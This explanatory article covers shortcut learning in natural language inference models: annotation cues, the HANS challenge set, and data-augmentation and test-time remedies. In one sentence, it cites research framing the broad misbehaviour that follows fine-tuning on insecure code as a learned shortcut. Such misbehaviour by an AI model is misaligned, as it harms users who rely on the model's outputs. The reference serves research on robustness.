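# Data augmentation and model restriction as remedies for dataset bias in language models

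## Dataset bias and the two ways to counter it

Dataset bias is a correlation between a surface cue in the input and the correct label that holds in one dataset but not in the task as a whole. The term does not refer to social prejudice here. A model learns by reducing its errors on training examples, so it can come to rely on any cue that predicts their labels. Researchers call the resulting decision rule a shortcut. It works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails elsewhere. The intended feature is the property the task is meant to test, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

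### How the cues got into the data

Much of the research on shortcuts in language models uses a single task, natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true.

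The resulting dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the captions without seeing the photos and wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including travel guides, government reports and telephone conversations. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in its training set, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest.

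Asking for one hypothesis per label keeps the labels balanced, but it also encourages workers with many captions to get through to find a formula for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) identified several such formulas. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one (*dog* became *animal*, *guitar* became *instrument*). For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose, a cause, or an adjective such as *tall* or *sad*. For contradictions, they used *no*, *nobody*, *never* and *nothing*, or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word *cat* also came to indicate contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have suggested some of these formulas, since their example about dogs contains both *animals* and *outdoors*, and its neutral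 hypothesis has a purpose clause.

Workers also seem to have produced entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, which made shared words a cue for entailment. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. Because the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed roughly 96% of the time. This skews the sample as a whole without making any single example wrong.

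Hiding the premise is a simple way to measure how much the hypothesis reveals about the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot do the task as posed, so it should do about as well as always guessing the most common label, which scores 34–35% on both datasets. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that uses only single words and short word sequences, and it scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI with a neural sentence encoder. They tested ten NLI datasets and beat the majority guess on six. On one of the six, which other researchers had generated automatically from annotations of semantic roles, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system with access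 to both sentences scored 80.6%.

Some of this accuracy could come from knowledge of the world, as Poliak and colleagues allow, because a hypothesis can be implausible on its face. A high hypothesis-only score also shows only that the cue is in the data, not that a model that sees both sentences relies on it. To test for such reliance, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Reliance on cues would produce such a gap, but some of it could also arise because hypotheses with no tell-tale word may be harder to judge.

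### A test on which the shortcut fails

The SNLI and matched MultiNLI test sets are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. They contain the same cues, so a model that has learned a shortcut can score as well as one that has learned to draw inferences. The mismatched MultiNLI set covers different genres, but workers wrote its hypotheses by the same procedure, and the classifier that never saw the premises did almost as well on it. To distinguish the two kinds of model, researchers need a challenge set, which is a test set built so that a specific shortcut gives wrong answers.

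McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known such test set for NLI. It targets the shared-words cue in three versions, each after the first a special case of the one above it in the table. The table also gives the number of MultiNLI training pairs that agree and disagree with each rule, and the accuracy of BERT, the strongest model they tested, on HANS pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

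| Rule: the premise entails... | Pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
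| any complete phrase in its parse tree (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

Training leaves such a rule in place largely because few examples contradict it. Of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 2,419 have full lexical overlap, and the rule labels 89% of those correctly. A model that always followed it would make 261 errors on them, which would lower its training accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"). A model could label those 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

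To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not. They filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so that models could not use plausibility to guess the label. Where a template depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", because the two were often hard to tell apart for these sentences. This left two equally common labels, so random guessing scores 50%.

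BERT, the state of the art in 2019, was pre-trained on a large body of text and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. The table shows its much lower scores on the pairs where they give the wrong one. Three older models did even worse on those pairs on average, and none scored above 11% for any rule, though one that works from a parse tree beat BERT on the subsequence pairs (6% against 4%). BERT failed on every pair that merely swaps subject and object, although earlier work had found that the same pre-trained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which takes some grasp of what the subject is. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failures came more from the training data than from the network. Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern either, since Mechanical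 Turk workers, who averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, and three linguists averaged 97%.

These scores are old, but the finding has held up for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training scores 52.4% on HANS overall, averaged over three runs, and between 1% and 10% on each of the three kinds of non-entailment.

### Where current models stand

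Current large language models usually do NLI from a prompt, without training on any NLI dataset, and they do it well. The most direct recent evidence is in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentence pairs that could not have been in their training data. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. The eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without these cues, so they can evidently draw the inference without relying on them.

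They can still use the cues, though. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from both sentences and computed how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their advantage over chance (their score minus the score expected from chance) on the MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as *not*, *no* and *never*. The order reversed in all seven models tested this way, which kept 42–59% of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. This reversal is hard to explain unless the extra performance on the MultiNLI-style items came from the function words.

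How much this matters for ordinary use is less clear, because the models were answering corrupted sentences. On intact ones, they did nearly as well without cues as with them. The experiment shows that a model will rely on a cue when better information is missing, but not that it does so when the whole sentence is there. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had a single annotator. The study did not include HANS, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave lexical overlap as an open question.

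Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples brings the older problem back, because the model again learns whichever rules work on those examples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MultiNLI examples with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged. Both then scored 92–93% on MultiNLI. On HANS they got over 99% of the entailments right, but only 39% (Llama) and 45% (Qwen) of the non-entailments, which is far better than BERT but below the 50% expected from guessing. Without scores for the same models before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of the shortcut came from the 1,000 examples. Both models are also well behind the current best.

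Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, found that small models trained to imitate a larger one fall further behind it on data from a new source than on familiar data. They attribute part of the gap to spurious cues in the training set. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the idea of spurious cues beyond classification, treating the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code as a learned shortcut.

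Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B to write hypotheses for SNLI premises. Premise-blind classifiers reached 86–96% on these hypotheses, compared with 67–69% on the human-written ones in the 2018 studies. Some of the cues seem to be the same in both. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a premise-blind BERT trained on human-written SNLI scored 72% on SNLI itself and 88% on the hypotheses from GPT-4.

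### Two remedies

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction for input x_i, y_i is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. If a shortcut makes this sum small, nothing in the formula counts against it. One can change the examples or change the way the model learns from them.

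Data augmentation adds new or edited examples so that the cue predicts the label less well. For the overlap rule, this could mean adding thousands of pairs like the doctors and the lawyer, labelled "non-entailment", until following the rule causes more errors than it prevents. Someone has to know about the cue first, or produce examples varied enough to break its link to the label by accident. According to Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, the main drawback of repairing the dataset is that it deals with the biases people have recognised and may leave others in place.

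Model restriction leaves the examples unchanged and alters the training objective, the model's internal representation or the weight update, so that the model gains less from using the cue. In a product of experts, for instance, the main model is trained in combination with a deliberately limited model that predicts the label from the cue alone. Researchers often call these methods "model-centric" and contrast them with "data-centric" methods, which include more than augmentation.

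A few methods are hard to classify as augmentation or restriction. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tests a version in which the weight is proportional to 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability that a model relying on the cue assigns to the correct label. An example with p_i = 0.9 therefore counts for one eighth as much as an example with p_i = 0.2. Ravichander and colleagues class reweighting as model-centric, while Du and colleagues list it among the data-centric methods. Under the definition above, it is restriction because it adds no examples. Filtering changes the data by deleting examples that the cue solves, but it is not augmentation. The distinction between changing the data and changing the loss is thin here, because deleting an example has the same effect on the summed loss as giving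 it a weight of zero.

With either remedy, a better score on a challenge set does not show whether the model has learned the intended feature or switched to another cue. HANS, for example, penalises answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap, but a model can stop doing that without learning anything about who did what to whom. Ravichander and colleagues planted two cues in datasets and found cases where training a model against one cue made it rely more on the other.

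A drop in accuracy after treatment is also ambiguous. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proved that in a simple linear model with several cues, neutralising one cue can turn correct answers into errors even when the weights on the others don't change. This occurs on examples where the neutralised cue happened to point to the right label and outweighed the cues that pointed to the wrong one.

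## Adding training examples that break the shortcut

To counter a shortcut with data augmentation, researchers usually identify the cue the model relies on, produce examples in which that cue points to the wrong label, and label them correctly. They then add these counterexamples to the training set and retrain the model.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and 900 of them are entailments. A model that uses only this overlap to predict entailment will be right on 90% of these pairs. Adding 800 non-entailments with the same overlap makes 900 of each kind, and the same model is now right half the time. Its lowest possible average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label) comes from predicting "entailment" with a probability equal to the share of entailments, and the added pairs raise that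 loss from 0.33 to 0.69. To get a lower loss, the model has to use something that distinguishes the entailments from the non-entailments, such as who did what to whom.

How many examples to add depends on the rest of the data. If only a third of all pairs are entailments, as in MultiNLI, overlap still predicts entailment when half of the overlapping pairs are entailments. Bringing that share down to a third would take 1,700 additions rather than 800. The additions can still be a small fraction of the dataset. MultiNLI has 2,158 full-overlap pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it, so balancing them would take 1,897 counterexamples, less than half a percent of its training set.

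### Counterexamples from templates

The easiest way to produce counterexamples is to rewrite existing sentences by rule. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MultiNLI. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair "neutral". A program used MultiNLI's parse trees to pick suitable sentences. Nobody checked the output, and some of it is odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"). Some labels are also wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

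Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs added. They did 15 runs for each size and compared the results with 100 runs on MultiNLI alone. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself stayed at 84%. The table shows average accuracy on HANS.

| HANS pairs | No additions | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment (all) | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
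| – subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

The rise from 28% to 73% is large, but it covers only one of the three kinds of non-entailment. Accuracy on the overlap pairs that are entailments fell by 19 points, and overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. Still, with 1,215 added examples, BERT did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs, which would be unlikely if it still followed the overlap rule.

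BERT also improved on constructions that were not in the added pairs. For example, it became much more accurate on pairs like "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the first sentence does not entail the second. Min and colleagues take this as further evidence that the problem lies mainly in the training data, not in BERT's representations of syntax. If those representations were missing, BERT would have to learn each construction separately. That may be the case for passives, where accuracy stayed very low. Adding 1,215 passive examples instead of swapped ones didn't help either, with accuracy at 1%.

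Surprisingly few examples were needed. With 405 added, the overlap rule would still give the correct label for about 76% of MultiNLI's full-overlap pairs, by the counts above, yet BERT had largely stopped following it. A model can therefore stop relying on a cue before the training data fully balances it.

The form of the counterexample mattered more. When Min and colleagues kept the original MultiNLI premise ("There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection") and replaced only the hypothesis, adding 1,215 examples raised accuracy on the overlap non-entailments to just 44%. This is probably because the two sentences no longer share all their words, so many of these pairs don't directly contradict the overlap rule. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label gave no reliable improvement.

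### Counterexamples written by people

A template can only make changes that someone has written a rule for. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired Mechanical Turk workers to edit examples by hand. The workers had to make a new label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Such edited examples, together with their originals, are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

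Part of the data came from IMDb, a film website. Workers turned positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, for instance by changing "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and three stars to eight. The rest came from SNLI. Workers rewrote the hypothesis while keeping the premise fixed and, in a separate task, rewrote the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed. They did each task for both of the other labels, so each original pair produced four new ones. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors", and one worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9%. The researchers inspected the edited reviews themselves and rejected about 2%. The final training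 sets had 1,707 edited reviews and 6,664 edited sentence pairs.

The method does not require anyone to identify the cue. Workers leave words unrelated to the label unchanged, so those words appear in both versions, once under each label. In the original reviews, *horror* went with negative ratings and *romantic* with positive ones, and a linear classifier gave both words high weights. Once Kaushik and colleagues added the edited reviews, neither word predicted the rating. Similarly, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 60% on the test set after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44% after training on a mix of original and edited pairs of the same size.

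With 8,300 training pairs in each case, the mixed set raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with edited premises from 45% to 65%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 78% to 74%. Training on 500,000 original pairs also helped. BERT then scored 74% on pairs with edited hypotheses, compared with 70% with the mixed set, but only 54% on pairs with edited premises.

These edited test pairs come from the same pool of workers and instructions as the edited training pairs, so some of the gain may just reflect familiarity with their style. Results on text from other sources are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half of them edited. Including the edited reviews raised accuracy from 80% to 85% on Amazon reviews, from 79% to 83% on tweets and from 85% to 89% on Yelp reviews. Later work found that edited data can also fail to help,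 or introduce new shortcuts.

The main drawback is cost. Workers in the pilot studies needed four or five minutes per edit. The project cost $10,778, or a little under a dollar for each of the roughly 11,500 finished examples. At that rate, editing every training pair in MultiNLI once would cost about $370,000.

### Flipping the label or keeping it

Subject-object swaps and most of the workers' edits flip the label. For example, the premise "A boy in a large pool" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", and a model might predict the contradiction from *nobody* alone. Changing the premise to "An empty pool" makes the pair an entailment, though the hypothesis still contains *nobody*. A model trained on both versions learns that the word doesn't determine the label and that it has to use the premise. Other edits keep the label and change the cue, which teaches a model something different.

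If we instead change the hypothesis to "The pool is empty", the pair is still a contradiction but no longer contains the cue. This teaches the model to recognise contradictions without the cue, but it doesn't penalise the rule that *nobody* means contradiction, because that rule is still right every time it applies. To weaken the rule with label-preserving edits, we have to add *nobody* to entailment and neutral pairs as well.

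An edit that changes neither the label nor the cue does not help break the shortcut. Min and colleagues added pairs such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection". These pairs are entailments with almost complete word overlap, so they support the shortcut. BERT's accuracy on non-entailments with word overlap stayed between 20% and 30%.

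Paraphrasing is the most common label-preserving edit. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a version that translates the hypothesis into German and back, which might turn "The pets are sitting on a couch" into "The animals sit on a sofa". This removes a cue only if the translation replaces the word that carries it. The study also replaced words in the hypothesis with near neighbours or with BERT's predictions.

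A third technique from that study, text swap, exchanges the premise and hypothesis, so the words that gave away the label are now in the premise. For example, "There are animals outdoors" becomes the premise for "Two dogs are running through a field", which changes the label from entailment to neutral. Contradictions keep their label, because the order of two sentences doesn't affect whether both can be true. The remaining pairs need new labels, which the researchers took from a group of trained RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a successor to BERT), so the models' mistakes entered the training data.

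Gender-swapped text is an early example of label-preserving augmentation. The cue is a word's gender, which may predict the answer in the training data without being relevant to it. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) used a dictionary of pairs such as *he*/*she* and *actor*/*actress* to make a gender-swapped copy of the training text for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same thing. The swap doesn't change the correct answers, and because each text now exists in both versions, neither gender goes with one answer more than with another. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen".

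Swapping gendered words from a list can produce errors, though. *Her* can correspond to *his* or *him*, "Queen Elizabeth" should not become "King Elizabeth", and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "she gave birth" turning into "he gave birth". Fine-tuning on many unnatural sentences can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) therefore had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then removed the sentences whose meaning was most uncertain for the smaller model they wanted to train, for example the worst 30%. To measure this uncertainty, they sampled several rephrasings of a sentence, grouped those that entailed each other, and computed how widely the probability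 was spread over the groups. They report less gender bias than with plain swapping and no loss in language modelling, in models from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B.

### Counterexamples from language models

Language models can do the crowdworkers' job for much less money, but automatic edits don't always change the label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a positive review that begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and goes on to say that the writer can't wait to buy the game. An earlier program for making reviews negative replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately", which left the review just as positive. Training on this edited review with the label "negative" would teach a model something false. Howard and colleagues allowed larger changes. They kept content words such as *Dreamcast* and had a version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on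 text of the opposite sentiment, write a new sentence around them. Training on these sentences gave better results than training on automatic minimal edits in nearly all their tests, including those on tweets and on reviews of other products.

In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated counterexamples without specifying a cue to break. They first trained a weak classifier on 2,000 random MultiNLI examples, which is enough to pick up the cues but not much else. They counted an example as strongly biased if this classifier was confident of the correct label. They sorted the training set into five groups by this score and fine-tuned GPT-2 to write an example for a given label and group, so that they could request examples from the less biased groups. Using only the least biased group gave repetitive results, and many premises just negated the hypothesis with *not*, so they drew on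 the two least biased groups and updated the weak classifier as they went.

After five rounds, the training set had grown from 393,000 to about a million examples. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61% to 72%, and on matched MultiNLI from 84% to 85%. When Wang and colleagues generated data without the group labels, HANS accuracy was only 63%, so most of the gain came from the steering rather than the extra data. The earlier *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) also generated new NLI pairs, but filtered them with a list of known cues.

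Newer systems use general-purpose language models as editors. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) had GPT-5-mini edit SNLI premises to change the label while keeping the hypothesis, which contains the cue, the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", originally an entailment, the new premise has the boys jumping on a trampoline inside. Two language models had to approve each edit. In the original data, every hypothesis containing *nobody is* was a contradiction. Among the edited pairs and their originals, half were contradictions and half were entailments, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out the neutral label.

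His experiment also shows why the mixing step matters. He took ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT already trained on SNLI, and continued training it on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. When he mixed in an equal number of random SNLI examples, drawing a new sample for each pass through the data, accuracy was 88.4%. With or without mixing, the share of cases in which the model got both the original and its edited version right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. However, the test cases came from the same editing process as the training data, and he did not test the model on an outside challenge set.

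Another approach does not require edits to be small. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, so that "I love In-N-Out" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out). They changed the triples that determine the label, kept those that contain the cue, shuffled or dropped some of the rest, and had the language model write a new text from the result. This produces more varied examples than minimal edits do, and they report higher accuracy than with other augmentation methods in most of their comparisons.

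To decide which words matter, they trained several classifiers on the original data. They treated words that most of the classifiers relied on as relevant to the label, and words that only a minority relied on as cues. This test for dataset bias is questionable because all the classifiers may learn a cue if it is strong enough, and the method would then treat it as part of the meaning unless someone had listed it by hand.

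### Finding the cue

Most of these methods depend on someone knowing what to break. For single words and short phrases, counting is often enough. Román Jaimes scored each two-word phrase w for each label l with

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)],

where count(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label. The second factor is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. The first favours common phrases, but only mildly, because of the logarithm. In SNLI, *nobody is* occurs 1,784 times with "contradiction" and never with another label, and it scores 8.3. *In the* occurs 33,127 times with "contradiction", but only 42% of its uses have that label, so it scores about 2.4. An older version of the formula, with the frequency itself in place of its logarithm, puts *in the* at the top of the list.

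Counting phrases will not find a cue such as word overlap, which depends on both sentences. *UNMASK* automates a wider search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. To test whether a particular model uses a pattern, the system has another language model remove it from an example without changing the example's label, then checks whether the tested model's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls.

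On MultiNLI, this search rediscovered the overlap and negation cues without human help. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, so different models may need different counterexamples for the same dataset. The search can only find patterns that a language model proposes and a short program can express.

### Editing the input instead of the training data

All of this requires access to the model's weights and a labelled training set, which people who use someone else's model often lack. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model alone and edit its input. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence at the end in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect, or is unsure. For each input, an editor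 produces one version with each of the three sentences. The model then makes a prediction for every version, and the final answer is a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(x_s),

where x_s is the input with the cue set to value s, M(x_s) is the model's probability for the label "correct", and the weights w_s(x) add up to 1. As long as the weights don't depend on which sentence the user actually wrote, neither does the answer.

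Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about how the data arise, the best weight for a value s is the probability that a training example with the same relevant content would have had that value:

w_s(x) = P_train(S = s | relevant content of x).

With these weights, the average equals the probability of the label given the content alone. But the weights depend on the training data, which the user can't see, and in general no one can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

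The right weights can differ even when the model's predictions are identical. Suppose a model gives a label 90% probability when a cue is present and 10% when it is absent. If the cue appeared in 90% of training examples with that label and 10% of the others, the content alone makes the label 50% likely, and the versions with and without the cue should each get a weight of 0.5. If the cue instead appeared in 50% of examples with the label and 1.2% of the others, the content makes the label only 18% likely, and the version with the cue should get a weight of 0.1. Unlabelled test data can't be used to tell which case applies, because they don't include how often each label occurs or how often the cue appeared with each label in training.

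One way around this is to weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. This works if those probabilities match the model's training data and if the editor produces versions whose probabilities differ only because of the cue, not because one is clumsier. When these conditions fail, equal weights are a safe fallback. In theory, changing the cue shifts the log-odds of the label by the same amount for every input, so an equally weighted average still ranks inputs correctly, although the label probabilities may be off.

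Matton and colleagues choose between the two with three checks that need no labels. They use the model-based weights only if the cue noticeably affects predictions, the weights are not concentrated on one version, and the weights and predictions imply a similar link between cue and label.

They tested the method on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion "incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones, and the test set reversed these percentages. A second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the cue. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and a score near 0 means the model follows the cue and is wrong almost every time.

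| Task and training | Input as given | Average over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned on whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, fine-tuned on label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
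| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

On occupation, editing the input worked about as well as retraining on balanced data. On maths, the fine-tuned models ranked solutions fairly well, but they were right only 52–60% of the time when judging whether each one was correct, partly because their probabilities were distorted.

The method also requires more computation at prediction time, since every input needs an edited version and a prediction for each value of the cue. Swapping an opinion sentence is easy, but the biographies needed Claude Opus to edit them and a second model to check the edits. The user must know the cue and all its possible values in advance. If the cue is still predictive in the new data, ignoring it loses useful information. On a test set where the opinions matched the solutions as they had in training, averaging over edits lowered the maths score of the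 models fine-tuned on whole text from 0.961 to 0.725.

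## What a model learns from added counterexamples

A model that relies on a shortcut gets counterexamples wrong during training, but this doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use the intended feature instead. It could switch to another cue, or stop using the first one and guess. These outcomes are hard to tell apart in real datasets, because they contain many cues and nobody has a full list. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) therefore uses an artificial task with one cue and one intended feature.

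### One cue and four intended features

Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the label was 1 or 0. The cue was the number 2, anywhere in the sequence. The intended feature, which always determined the label, was one of the four in the table below (the examples are shortened). The base training set had 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the cue and the intended feature and were labeled 1. The rest contained neither and were labeled 0, so a model could label every sequence correctly just by looking for a 2.

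| Intended feature | Example | MDL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The model was a small LSTM with no pretraining. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The test sequences drew their other numbers from a separate vocabulary, so memorising particular pairs of numbers would not help.

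The last column of the table gives the minimum description length (MDL), which measures how hard a feature is to learn. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the sequences, while only the sender knows which ones contain the feature. The sender transmits this information in blocks, one label per sequence. After each block, both of them train the same network on all the labels sent so far, and they use its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

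MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ p(y_j | x_j),

where n₁ is the size of the first block, which costs one bit per label, and the sum runs over all later labels. In the sum, p(y_j | x_j) is the probability that the latest network gives to the correct label y_j for sequence x_j. A confident correct prediction (p = 0.99) costs about 0.01 bits, a coin flip costs 1 bit, and a confident mistake (p = 0.01) costs 6.6 bits. A feature that the network learns from a few examples therefore has a low MDL. One that takes many examples has a high MDL, even if the network detects it just as well in the end.

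Jha and colleagues computed MDL on 200,000 sequences, so pure guessing would give an MDL of 200,000 bits, and the hardest feature's MDL was higher than that. In a follow-up study, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) attribute such high values to networks that overfit the early blocks and then make confident mistakes. When the network trained directly on each feature with all the labels available, its error was always below 7.5%, so it could learn every feature.

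### Telling the decision rules apart

The test set had 10,000 sequences of each kind: those with only the cue, only the intended feature, both, and neither. Together, the accuracies on these four kinds indicate which rule a model follows.

| Decision rule | Cue only (correct: 0) | Intended only (correct: 1) | Both (correct: 1) | Neither (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the cue is present | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
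| Always 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 if the cue and the intended feature are both present | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 if the intended feature is present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

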